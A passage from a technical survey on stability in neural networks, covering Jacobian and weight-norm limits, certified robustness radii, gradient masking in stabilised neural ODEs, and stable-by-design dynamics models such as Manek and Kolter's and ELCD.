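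One remedy is to let the margin shrink with V or with |x|², as LyaNet's κV and Korda's condition do. A valid V can then satisfy the decrease condition everywhere. But a covering proof needs ever finer samples as the margin approaches zero, so no finite set of samples can complete it.

The other remedy is to leave out a small ball around the equilibrium. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) does this for systems with random disturbances, where the expected value of V has to fall, and checks the rest on a grid. Such a check proves something weaker than asymptotic stability. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) show that if V falls by more than m at every step outside the ball, and the trajectory cannot leave the checked region, then the trajectory enters the ball after at most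 V(x(0))/m steps, rounded up. If it later leaves the ball, it returns.

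## Penalising Jacobians and weight norms, and the claim that this makes classifiers robust

Some regularisers, unlike the Lyapunov risk, don't need a function V. They are based on the indirect method, in which the Jacobian determines whether small changes decay. They reduce the Jacobian's norm at the training points, the operator norm of each layer's weights, or the weights' eigenvalues. Researchers use them on learned models of physical systems, where stability has its usual meaning, and on image classifiers, in the hope that small changes to an image will no longer change the prediction.

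### The Jacobian at the training points

If J is the Jacobian of a network at the input x, a small change e in the input changes the output by about Je. A common penalty is the sum of the squared entries of J, averaged over the training points. This sum is at least the square of J's operator norm, so a small sum limits how far J can stretch a change. But the sum can be much larger than the squared norm. For the identity map on 100 dimensions, which stretches nothing, the squared norm is 1 and the sum is 100, so the penalty would still push this map to shrink its inputs.

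Computing all of J takes one backward pass through the network for each output. A single backward pass is enough to estimate the sum of J's squared entries. This pass computes vᵀJ, where v is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of vᵀJ equals that sum on average.

*Deep Neural Networks as Finite-Step Hopfield Dynamics*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses a different penalty. It treats each layer as one downhill step on an energy function, like that of a Hopfield network, a classic recurrent network that settles into stored patterns. If all layers share their weights, the operator norm of the Jacobian governs how fast a small perturbation grows. The paper penalises a quantile of the Jacobian to suppress layer updates that expand perturbations. A quantile is the value below which a chosen share of the numbers falls,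 so penalising a high quantile targets the worst cases rather than the average. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network became more robust to image perturbations and kept its accuracy on clean images. MNIST is among the easiest image datasets, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

All these penalties act only where there is training data. For example, the map f(x) = 0.5x + x³ has the derivative 0.5 + 3x², which is below 1 when |x| is below about 0.41. If every training point lies in that interval, a penalty on derivatives above 1 is exactly zero, but iterates starting from x = 0.72 still diverge to infinity.

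### Estimating an operator norm by power iteration

Limiting the weights instead of the Jacobian removes the dependence on training points, because a weight matrix A is the same for every input. The method then requires A's operator norm after every training update. Computing this norm exactly would be slow for large layers, but power iteration can estimate it.

1. Pick a random vector u of length 1.
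2. Compute Au, and then Aᵀ(Au).
3. Take the square root of the length of the result as the estimate of the norm.
4. Divide the result by its length to get the next u, and go back to step 2.

This works because AᵀA has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each round multiplies the component of u along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the square of the operator norm, so the component along its eigenvector soon outgrows the rest. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), starting from u = (1, 0), the first three estimates are 1.015, 2.1179 and 2.1180, the last of which is correct to four decimals.

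Convergence is this fast only because the two eigenvalues of AᵀA, 4.486 and 0.014, are far apart. If a matrix's two largest stretching factors differ by 1%, each round removes only about 2% of the error in the direction of u. Ehrhardt and colleagues therefore run many rounds before training starts and keep the resulting u. Each training update barely changes the weights, so one round after each update is enough to keep the estimate close.

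The estimate approaches the norm from below, since no vector of length 1 can be stretched by more than the operator norm. If the iteration stops early, the true norm may exceed the limit even when the estimate is within it.

### The product bound and how loose it is

Suppose a network applies layers with Lipschitz constants L₁, L₂, …, L_k in turn. The first layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most L₁, the second multiplies the resulting distance by at most L₂, and so on. The whole network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most L₁·L₂·…·L_k. If a layer multiplies by a weight matrix and then applies a ReLU, its constant is at most the operator norm of the matrix, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

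In a deep network, small differences in the limit on each layer's norm change the overall bound a great deal. With 20 layers of norm 1.2, the bound is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. With norm 0.9, it is about 0.12, so differences between inputs shrink to at most about 12% of their original size by the last layer.

A network reaches the bound only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most. Otherwise the bound can be far too large. For example, if one layer multiplies one coordinate by 1.2 and the other by 0.8, and the next layer swaps these factors, each layer has norm 1.2, but the pair multiplies both coordinates by 0.96. Ten such pairs shrink every change in the input to 0.66 of its size, but the bound for these 20 layers is 1.2^20, or about 38.

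A residual layer, which computes x + F(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L_F, where L_F is the constant of F. The bound for twenty such layers with L_F = 0.2 is therefore 1.2^20, or about 38 again, even though each F alone shrinks every difference by at least a factor of five.

### A penalty or a hard limit

A penalty adds a multiple of the squared norms to the loss, and training then trades them off against accuracy. A hard limit rescales the weights after each update,

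W ← W·min(1, β/‖W‖)

where ‖W‖ is the operator norm and β the chosen limit.

For a network with a single weight w, the sum of the loss (w − 1.5)² and the penalty μw² is smallest at w = 1.5/(1 + μ). With μ = 0.1 the weight is about 1.36, still above 1, and it falls to 1 only when μ reaches 0.5. If the loss is (w − 3)² instead, the same μ = 0.5 leaves the weight at 2. The hard limit with β = 1 gives w = 1 in both cases.

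So with a penalty, the norms can still exceed the limit where fitting the data requires it, and they have to be measured after training to find out whether they do. With a hard limit, the product bound holds throughout training, up to the error of the power iteration.

Rescaling is not the only way to enforce a limit. Ehrhardt and colleagues use residual layers of the form

x − h·Aᵀ·ReLU(Ax + b)

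Each layer is an Euler step down a convex function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant ‖A‖², so it never increases the distance between two inputs as long as the step size h is at most 2/‖A‖². When training makes A larger, the method leaves the weights unchanged and splits the layer into more steps, each shorter. This takes more computation but keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1.

### Layer-by-layer limits from Lyapunov conditions

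Limiting every layer to norm 1 can make a network too rigid to fit its data. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore derive a separate limit for each layer. They give each layer two numbers, δ and ν. If two inputs to the layer differ by Δu and its outputs by Δy, they require

Δuᵀ·Δy − δ|Δy|² − ν|Δu|² > 0

Control engineers read this as an energy balance, in which the layer dissipates some of the energy that enters it. For positive δ, it implies

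|Δy|² ≤ (1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ)·|Δu|²

and training keeps the norm of the layer's weights below the number in brackets. In a network for CIFAR-10, for example, the five limits were 1.76, 2.46, 2.46, 2.46 and 1.01. The middle layers have more freedom because, in this theory, the first and last layers matter most for robustness.

The networks did become more robust. Under a 100-step attack that could move an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.4, the CIFAR-10 network with these limits classified 51.0% of images correctly, against 36.7% for ordinary training. Under a weaker attack of size 0.1, ordinary training did slightly better, at 73.0% against 72.0%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the best set of limits raised accuracy under a one-step attack of size 0.4 from 34% to 38%.

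The theory behind the limits is much weaker than these results. The energy condition implies a limit on the layer's stretching, but Rahnama and colleagues need the reverse, that a limit on the weights implies the energy condition, which is false. Zero weights satisfy any limit, but they make Δy zero, so the left side of the condition is −ν|Δu|², which is negative for the positive ν used in the experiments. Combining the layers also requires a matrix of the δ's and ν's to be positive definite. The matrix in the paper's worked example is not, since its top left 2×2 block has a negative determinant, 0.03·1.24 − 0.25.

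The paper reports that the whole network's output always stayed within its bound under attack. But the printed bounds use the attack size ε where the formula has ε². The following figures are for a three-layer network on MNIST with δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28.

| Attack size ε | Mean change in output | Printed bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 |
| 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.275 |
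| 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.413 |

The measured change exceeds the correct bound in every row and in the paper's other two settings. The ordinary product bound does hold. With a limit of 1.83 on each of the three layers, the output can change by at most 6.1 times the attack size, and the measured factor is about 2.4, compared with about 12 under ordinary training. So norm limits greatly reduced the network's sensitivity, but the Lyapunov argument doesn't explain the size of the reduction.

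### Limiting eigenvalues in learned dynamics

Norm limits have a firmer basis when a network predicts the next state of a system and then takes its own output as input. Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2020), in *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*, write such a network as

x(t+1) = A(x)·x + b(x)

Here A(x) is the product of the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix between each consecutive pair representing the activation functions at state x. The vector b(x) is the combined effect of the biases. If the operator norm of A(x) is below 1, then V(x) = |x| can rise by at most |b(x)| in one step. V falls wherever the norm is below 1 − |b(x)|/|x|. Without biases, V is therefore a Lyapunov function, and the state converges to zero if the norm stays below 1 by a fixed amount.

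The norms are below 1 if every weight matrix has a norm below 1 and the activation function never enlarges a number. Drgoňa and colleagues try several ways of constraining the weight matrices. One writes each matrix in terms of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and keeps them within a chosen range, which controls the operator norm directly. Two others control the eigenvalues, and the theorem doesn't cover these methods because a matrix with small eigenvalues can have a large norm. For example, one of them allows a matrix whose two rows are both close to (0.9, 0), which has eigenvalues of about 0.9 and 0 but a norm of about 1.27.

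Such a network can still be stable for another reason, which is that the entries in each row of the weight matrix are non-negative and sum to at most 0.9. The matrix therefore shrinks a vector's largest coordinate, in absolute value, by at least a tenth. Every layer shrinks the state by this measure, and without biases the state converges to zero. The other eigenvalue method has the same property when the centre and radius of the disc containing the matrix's eigenvalues add up to less than 1.

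In experiments with random eight-layer networks of two state variables, the state converged when the weight norms were below 1, and the dynamics were unstable in an example with norms above 1. Four-layer networks with the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, appeared to have a large unstable region even though their weight norms were at most 1. This region can't really be unstable, because the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, which makes such a network a contraction everywhere.

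Drgoňa and colleagues also trained networks on two simulated industrial processes without limiting the norms. For two connected water tanks, which are stable, the learned state map had norms below 1 everywhere. For a chemical reactor that heats itself up, the norms were above 1 in part of the state space, in line with the reactor's unstable behaviour. A hard limit of 1 would have ruled out this map.

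The paper also describes a penalty, max(1, ‖A(x)‖), which is constant when the norm is below 1. This penalty constrains the network less than the matrix constructions do, but it provides no guarantees.

### A norm limit in large language models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applies a hard norm limit at a much larger scale. In an ordinary transformer, as in a ResNet, each layer adds its output to a single stream of numbers. Hyper-connections replace this stream with several parallel ones. A layer then computes, in the notation of *mHC-SSM* (2026),

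x(l+1) = H·x(l) + (the layer's own output)

where H is a learned matrix that mixes the streams. From the first layer to the last, the streams pass through the product of all these matrices. If nothing limits H, this product can grow or shrink exponentially with depth.

In December 2025 DeepSeek proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their use in the company's V4 models. They force H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Any such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. A permutation preserves length because it only reorders the streams, and an average of vectors of equal length can't be longer than they are. The operator norm of H is therefore at most 1. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so the same bound holds for the product of these matrices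 across any number of layers.

The norm is also never below 1, because mixing leaves the streams unchanged when they are all equal. This suits a deep network, which has to carry information through many layers. It also means the mixing is not a contraction and does not make all states converge to a single equilibrium.

The method obtains H by exponentiating the entries of a learned matrix to make them positive, then repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns to sum to 1 (*cmHC*, 2026). Yang and Gao (2026) point out in *mHC-lite* that a finite number of rescalings leaves an error that can build up with depth. If every row summed to 1.01, 60 layers would amplify equal streams by a factor of 1.8. Yang and Gao instead build H as a weighted average of permutation matrices, so its rows and columns sum to exactly 1. Their models performed as well or better, trained faster with a simple implementation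 and did not show the remaining instabilities.

The limit applies only to the mixing and not to the layer's own output, so a small change to the input can still grow as it passes through the network. DeepSeek uses the constraint to stabilise training, which is a different goal from robustness to attacks.

### An equilibrium for each class

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people hardly notice, yet a classifier gets it wrong. Lyapunov theory offers a possible defence for neural differential equations, the type of network LyaNet uses. Suppose the image sets the starting state and each class has its own asymptotically stable equilibrium. A slightly altered image then starts at a slightly different state, converges to the same equilibrium and gets the same label. Ehrhardt and colleagues outline this idea, which Kang and colleagues developed in 2021 with Lyapunov-stable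 equilibrium points.

The argument leaves out what happens near the boundary between two regions of attraction, as a one-dimensional example shows. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has two asymptotically stable equilibria, at −1 and 1, which can stand for two classes. Every positive starting point converges to 1 and every negative one to −1. Starting points of 0.5 and 0.6 lead to the same equilibrium, consistent with the argument. But starting points of −0.01 and 0.01 lead to opposite equilibria, so the difference between them grows from 0.02 to 2. Any classifier of this kind has to pull states apart near the boundary. An image's robustness depends on its distance from that boundary, which the stability of the equilibrium doesn't determine.

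These networks also usually stop at time 1, when the state that started at 0.01 has only reached 0.027. Convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that the state is near its limit when it is passed to the output layer. Any layers that turn the image into the starting state can also enlarge a small change in the image before the differential equation begins.

### When the attack fails but the network isn't robust

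Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, tested a defence of this general type that they had designed themselves. Its blocks follow the equations

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)
dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

where σ is an increasing activation function and γ a small damping constant. Without σ and γ, the state only rotates, and its length never changes.

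Their proof of stability shows that, for γ > 0, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts at every state. That isn't enough, since the Jacobian changes along a trajectory and the eigenvalues at single states don't determine the long-run behaviour. A Lyapunov function does give a proof for the equilibrium at zero if σ(0) = 0. Let s be the vector of all the inputs to σ, and let V be the sum of the integrals of σ from 0 to each entry of s. Then

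dV/dt = −γ|σ(s)|²

because the terms with W cancel. With γ > 0, V falls and every trajectory converges to zero, so in the long run all images would end at the same state. In the experiments γ was 0. V then stays constant, and nothing converges. In neither case does V limit the distance between two trajectories, and with a nonlinear σ and no damping, neighbouring states can circle at different speeds and drift apart.

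At first the results looked very good. On CIFAR-10, the stabilised networks, with ordinary training, classified images under a standard 20-step attack more accurately than a ResNet trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The attack uses the gradient to increase the loss and can change each pixel by up to about 8/255 of the brightness range. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

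| Network | Clean images | 20-step attack | 1,000-step attack | Attack without gradients | Attack with another loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks stabilised | 89.4 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 11.2 |
| Only the first layer stabilised | 91.6 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 11.7 | 0 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 76.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 66.0 | 39.8 |

The last two attacks rely less, or not at all, on the gradient of the usual loss. They reduced the accuracy of the stabilised networks to between 0 and 15%, while the ResNet withstood them much better. Most of the images that had seemed safe were therefore vulnerable, and the standard attack had failed to find the changes that would fool the networks. Specialists call this obfuscated gradients, or gradient masking.

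Huang and colleagues attribute the masking to the differential equation solver. An adaptive solver chooses its own step sizes, which shift slightly as the image changes and disturb the gradient that the attack follows. In a larger network with a stabilised first layer, accuracy under the 20-step attack was between 58% and 71% with adaptive solvers and 0% with fixed steps. For a neural differential equation without the stabilising design, it was between 36% and 43% with adaptive solvers and again 0% with fixed steps.

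Fixed steps may have destroyed the networks' stability as well as the masking, which could also explain the difference between solvers. Euler's method with a step size of 1, for example, doubles the energy of a frictionless oscillator at every step. But the other attacks broke the same networks that had done well with an adaptive solver, so those networks were not robust, whatever caused the failure with fixed steps.

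Accuracy under one gradient attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness, especially for a network with an adaptive solver. In retests of LyaNet, the measured error also depended heavily on the attack. These results don't show that every stability-based defence fails.

### The certified radius

A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of attack. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Let m be the margin at the image x, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance. If another image y differs from x by less than m/(2L), no score can change by as much as m/2. The highest score therefore falls by less than m/2, every other score rises by less than m/2, and the order at the top stays the same. The prediction is certain not to change within the radius

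m/(2L)

A slightly more careful argument gives a radius 41% larger. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2·L times the distance the input moves, since the vector that picks out this difference has length √2. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of m/(√2·L).

With a margin of 3 and the product bound of 38 from above, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.04. If L is 1, the radius is 1.5. A certificate based on a loose bound on L is still valid, but its radius can be too small to be useful. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the radius, because m and L grow by the same factor.

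The robustness of a classifier with a fixed number of layers depends on the total stretching between input and output, so a bound of this kind matters more than asymptotic stability. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) is asymptotically stable, but a network that applies it twice still stretches some changes by a factor of two. Conversely, a layer that enlarges every change by 1% is unstable if repeated forever, but 20 such layers enlarge a change by only 22% and hardly reduce the certified radius.

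Ehrhardt and colleagues tested networks built from their layers, which preserve or shrink distances, on Fashion-MNIST. These networks and an ordinary ResNet both classified about 88% to 89% of clean images correctly. Under 100-step attacks of various sizes, the constrained network was more accurate than the ResNet. The team expects similar gains on other datasets, but with a somewhat larger loss of clean accuracy. Three earlier papers, two of them by members of the same team, used this approach on larger datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

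The certificate also depends on how we measure distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an attack that changes each of them by 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74. To rule out every such attack, a classifier with L = 1 would need a margin of about 3.5 by the simpler formula, or 2.5 by the sharper one.

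## Building stability into the model

Penalties leave some violations in place, and limits on norms rule out many stable maps. Another approach is to design the model so that it satisfies a Lyapunov condition for every setting of its weights. Finding a Lyapunov function V for a given system is hard, but here the designer can fix the form of V first and build the model around it. Most of this work concerns models of physical systems learned from recorded trajectories.

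### Removing the part of the velocity that raises V

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, combine two networks. One of them, f̂, can be any network, and it proposes a velocity at each state x. The other supplies V. The model's actual velocity f must lower V at a rate of at least αV, for a chosen α > 0. If the proposal already does this, the model uses it unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts just enough along the gradient ∇V:

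f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇Vᵀf̂ + αV) / |∇V|²

With V(x) = |x|², α = 1 and the state (1, 0), V is 1 and its gradient is (2, 0). If the network outputs the velocity f̂ = (1, 1), then ∇Vᵀf̂ = 2, so V would rise at a rate of 2 when it should fall at a rate of at least 1. The ReLU gives 2 + 1 = 3, and subtracting the correction (2, 0)·3/4 = (1.5, 0) changes the velocity to (−0.5, 1). V now falls at a rate of exactly 1, and the velocity component perpendicular to the gradient is unchanged. An output of (−1, 1) would already lower V at a rate of 2, so it would need no correction.

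Training fits the corrected velocity f to the data and adjusts both networks by gradient descent. Whatever weights come out, V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt)·V(x(0)). If V also lies between ε|x|² and M|x|², this gives

|x(t)| ≤ √(M/ε) · e^(−αt/2) · |x(0)|

from every starting state, which is global exponential stability.

Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano (2022), in *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*, point out that the original theorem requires f̂(0) = 0 but doesn't state this condition on the network's output f̂. On the real line with V = x² and α = 1, if the network outputs a velocity of 1 everywhere, the model's velocity is 1 just to the left of zero and −x/2 to the right, and the formula gives 0/0 at zero. Subtracting f̂(0) from the network's output everywhere solves this problem.

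The theorem also covers only the exact solution of the differential equation, and Euler steps that are too long can again lose stability. In the example above, an Euler step from (1, 0) raises V if the step size is more than 0.8.

### A convex network for V

The correction divides by |∇V|², so the gradient must not vanish anywhere except at the equilibrium. Manek and Kolter ensure this by making V convex, because a convex function has zero gradient only at a global minimum. They use an input-convex network, whose layers compute

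z(i+1) = σ(U·z(i) + W·x + b)

where U has no negative entries and the activation σ is convex and never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying such a σ keeps it convex, so the property passes from layer to layer. W can have any sign because W·x is linear in the input. If g is the network's output, then

V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε|x|²

The first term is zero at the equilibrium and never negative, so V is at least ε|x|². Here σ is a ReLU with its corner rounded into a parabola, which makes the gradient continuous and keeps V below a multiple of |x|².

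The method doesn't need convexity, which rules out banana-shaped sublevel sets. Manek and Kolter optionally pass x through an invertible map before applying g. But the term containing g can then decrease as the state moves away from zero, and its gradient can cancel that of ε|x|². V would then have a critical point at a nonzero state, where its gradient is zero and the correction would again divide by zero.

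Newer designs allow bent sublevel sets without this problem. *PolarNet* (2026) is a network for V that has a single critical point by construction but need not be convex. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) uses |G(x) − G(0)|² for V, where G is an invertible network, with no added term.

### Pendulums and video textures

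Manek and Kolter tested their model on simulated pendulums with friction and up to eight links. The proposing network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the network for V had two of 60. With eight links (16 state variables), the errors of the stable model and a plain network both grew at first. Later in the simulation of about 1,000 steps, the stable model's error shrank while the plain network's kept growing. Part of this advantage comes from building the pendulum's resting point into the model, so that the true and predicted pendulums come to rest at the same point.

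A pendulum can also balance upright. The stable model can't reproduce this unstable equilibrium because V must decrease there.

In another experiment, an encoder turned video frames into a state of 320 numbers, the stable model moved this state forward in time, and a decoder turned it back into frames. When a plain network replaced the stable model, the state quickly diverged and the video froze into a static image. The stable model kept producing realistic frames for a long time. But its exact trajectories converge to a single state, so its video must eventually settle into a still image too.

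### Scaling the next state in discrete time

In discrete time the network proposes a next state y = f̂(x) rather than a velocity. The gradient at x reveals little about V at a distant y, so the projection no longer works. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, instead pull the proposal towards the equilibrium:

f(x) = γy, with γ = min(1, b·V(x)/V(y))

where b is a chosen number below 1. The state γy lies on the straight line between y and zero, so if V is convex,

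V(γy) ≤ γV(y) + (1 − γ)V(0) = γV(y) ≤ bV(x)

The first inequality follows from convexity, and the last from the choice of γ. Each step therefore multiplies V by at most b, whatever the starting state. This version needs no condition on f̂(0), because if f̂(0) is nonzero, γ is zero at the equilibrium and the state stays there.

The rule often corrects more than necessary. With V(x) = |x|², b = 0.9, x = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1), γ is 0.45. The next state is (0.45, 0.45), where V is about 0.41, although 0.9 would have been low enough. Lawrence and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which searches numerically for the γ at which V(γy) equals bV(x), about 0.67 in this example. The search also works for non-convex V, as long as V rises along every straight line out from the equilibrium.

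The search makes the model 1.5 to 3 times slower and gives only an approximate answer, so V is guaranteed to decrease only where (1 − b)·V(x) is at least as large as the search's tolerance. With the paper's settings (b = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.001), V(x) must be at least 0.1.

On one system with two state variables, two models with a convex V strayed from the true trajectory, while a model with a non-convex V and the numerical search followed it more closely. That model differed from the other two in both V and the scaling rule, so the comparison doesn't show which difference improved the result.

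For noisy systems, the network predicts the mean and spread of the next state. The method scales the mean in the same way and shrinks the spread along with it. The noise must therefore vanish at the equilibrium, which excludes systems with a constant random disturbance.

### Contracting models and learned coordinates

Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, need no correction step. Their model, Extended Linearized Contracting Dynamics (ELCD), multiplies the displacement from the equilibrium x* by a matrix that depends on the state:

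f(x) = A(x)·(x − x*), with A = −PᵀP + S − Sᵀ − αI

Networks supply the matrices P and S. If e = x − x* is the displacement from the equilibrium, its squared length changes at the rate 2eᵀAe. The term S − Sᵀ adds nothing to this rate because eᵀSe = eᵀSᵀe, and −PᵀP can only lower it. The rate is therefore at most −2α|e|², so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt). The term S − Sᵀ lets the state rotate, which is necessary for modeling a swinging pendulum.

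This proves convergence to one point, but not contraction. For example, f(x) = −(2 + sin 5x)·x has the required form with α = 1, but its slope near x = 0.63 is about +1.1, so neighbouring states there move apart at first. Jaffe and colleagues use a converse theorem to show that, on any closed and bounded region around the equilibrium, the model contracts under some measure of distance that varies from place to place. The argument relies only on exponential convergence, so it would apply to other smooth models with that property. However, it gives no practical limit on how far two trajectories can separate unless someone computes that measure.

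In its basic form, ELCD can't fit a system whose state moves away from the equilibrium before converging to it. For example, the linear system dx/dt = Ax, where A has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), is stable because both eigenvalues are −1, but at (1, 1) its velocity is (3, −1), which takes the state further from zero. In the coordinates z = (x₁, 4x₂), the matrix has rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1), and the distance to zero always falls.

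ELCD therefore learns an invertible change of coordinates φ along with the dynamics. In the original coordinates the Lyapunov function is |φ(x) − φ(x*)|², whose sublevel sets can bend. Jaffe and colleagues found that φ and the dynamics have to be trained together. When they fixed φ first, as an earlier contracting model called NCDS does, they could not get a reasonable fit.

The ELCD paper compares its model with three other stable models on handwritten curves, pendulums and steepest descent in a curved valley (the Rosenbrock function). Euclideanizing Flows follow a simple downhill motion in learned coordinates. NCDS has a symmetric Jacobian, so it can't rotate. Lower numbers are better.

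| Data | State variables | Manek and Kolter | Euclideanizing Flows | NCDS | ELCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 2 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Handwriting | 8 | 5.26 | 2.66 | 5.04 | 1.52 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 1.35 | 0.03 |
| Pendulum | 16 | 1.86 | 0.45 | 1.65 | 0.44 |
| Rosenbrock | 16 | no usable result | 3.57 | 3.68 | 2.57 |

ELCD had the lowest error throughout, though on the largest pendulum its lead is too small to matter. The measure averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other curve, so it ignores timing. On the pendulum and Rosenbrock data, the predictions also started from the same states as the training trajectories. The table therefore shows how well each model reproduces known paths but provides little evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

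For recurrent networks, recent work describes exactly which weights give contraction. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) considers networks of the form dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + u) and writes W as

W = 2√(1 − c)·DSG − D²G²

where D is diagonal with positive entries, G is positive definite and S has an operator norm of at most 1. Every such W meets the paper's condition for contraction at rate c, and every W that meets the condition has this form. With a single neuron, the formula produces every weight up to 1 − c, including −100, which a norm limit would reject. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, use an exact parameterisation of this kind in image classifiers, which were competitive with fewer parameters.

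### NAIS-Net and its proof

Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018), in *NAIS-NET*, applied the idea to image classifiers. A block of their network repeats the step

x(k+1) = x(k) + h·tanh(A·x(k) + B·u + b)

with the same weights each time. The input u enters at every step, so different images can lead to different equilibria. Without this, all images converged to the same state and the stable network could not learn.

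The method constrains A to the form −RᵀR − εI. Training adjusts R and then rescales it so that the squared entries of RᵀR sum to at most (1 − 2ε)². This keeps all eigenvalues of A between −(1 − ε) and −ε. Convolutional layers can't use a symmetric A, so the method limits the size of their filter entries instead.

Ciccone and colleagues claim that a block with tanh is globally asymptotically stable, with the distance to the equilibrium shrinking by a fixed factor per step. Their proof wrongly assumes that the linearisation approximates the network globally. Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so a step of size h can't move any coordinate by more than h. For example, if x(k+1) = x(k) − tanh(0.5·x(k)) starts at 100, the linearisation at zero halves the state at each step and predicts about 0.1 after ten steps, but the actual state is still about 90. In a footnote, they concede that their result could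 be called "almost global", or valid in every bounded set.

The block is nevertheless globally asymptotically stable when A is symmetric, as a Lyapunov function proves without any linearisation. Let x̄ be the equilibrium, let s = Ax + Bu + b, and take

V(x) = −½(x − x̄)ᵀA(x − x̄)

which is positive away from x̄ because A has only negative eigenvalues. Since s = A(x − x̄), one step changes V by

−h·sᵀtanh(s) − ½h²·tanh(s)ᵀA·tanh(s)

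Each entry of tanh(s) has the same sign as the entry of s and is no larger in size, so sᵀtanh(s) is at least |tanh(s)|². The second term is at most ½h²|tanh(s)|². Their sum is at most −(h − ½h²)·|tanh(s)|², which is negative for 0 < h ≤ 1 unless s = 0. V also grows without limit as the state moves away from x̄, so every trajectory converges to x̄, but not at the fixed rate claimed.

If ReLU replaces tanh, every state where s has no positive entry is an equilibrium. Each equilibrium then has others arbitrarily close to it, so none is asymptotically stable, although the paper claims that they are locally asymptotically stable.

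Stability also limits what a tanh block can compute. Its equilibrium is −A⁻¹(Bu + b), so a block that runs until it converges only applies a linear function to the input. To compute a nonlinear function, the block has to stop before it converges.

On CIFAR-100, the best NAIS-Net classified 66.1% of test images correctly, and a comparable ResNet 66.3%. The NAIS-Net paper emphasizes that its network had a gap between training and test accuracy a third smaller than the ResNet's. But the smaller gap came from lower training accuracy (86.9%, compared with 97.4% for the ResNet) rather than higher test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap was about 8 percentage points for both networks.

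### Systems that a globally stable model cannot fit

Stability built into a model holds for all weights, so no amount of data can remove it. The system dx/dt = −x + x³ converges to zero from any start between −1 and 1, and diverges from any start beyond them. At x = 2 its velocity is +6, but a model that is globally stable at zero must have a negative velocity there, so its error is more than 6 whatever its weights. Similarly, a model with a single, globally stable equilibrium at 1 can't fit dx/dt = x − x³, whose negative states converge to −1.

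These models also cannot represent cycles exactly, but they can approximate them closely over a limited time. For a frictionless oscillator with V(x) = |x|², Manek and Kolter's correction adds the velocity −(α/2)·x, which damps the motion. With α = 0.001, the oscillation still has 95% of its amplitude at time 100.

A small α has its own cost if the aim is to prove something about the real system. Let f_true be the real velocity. Along a real trajectory, V changes at a rate of at most

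−αV + |∇V|·|f_true − f|

so V is sure to fall only where the model's error is below αV/|∇V|. For V = |x|² this limit is α|x|/2, or 0.0005·|x| in the oscillator example. Kashima and colleagues prove a condition of this type for models that include a controller. If the error is small enough throughout a sublevel set of V, that set lies in the real system's region of attraction. Without a bound on the error, the built-in guarantee describes only the model.

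Chaotic systems never settle, so to model the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, Lawrence and colleagues used a related projection that limits each step's direction but doesn't guarantee stability. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) lists other extensions of Manek and Kolter's method, to time delays, controlled systems and trajectories that converge to a set of states instead of a single point. Such a set can be a closed loop, which allows cycles.

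### Several attractors

*Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs* (Sochopoulos, Gienger and Vijayakumar, 2024) allows V to be zero at several chosen attractors. Such a V also has critical points elsewhere. On a line, there must be a peak between two minima, and the original correction fails there. For dx/dt = x − x³ with V = (x² − 1)² and α = 1, the true velocity at x = 0.01 is about 0.01, but the corrected velocity is about 25 and grows without limit as x approaches zero.

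Their model, StableNODE, adds a small constant ε to the denominator. With L = ∇Vᵀf̂ + αV, the velocity is

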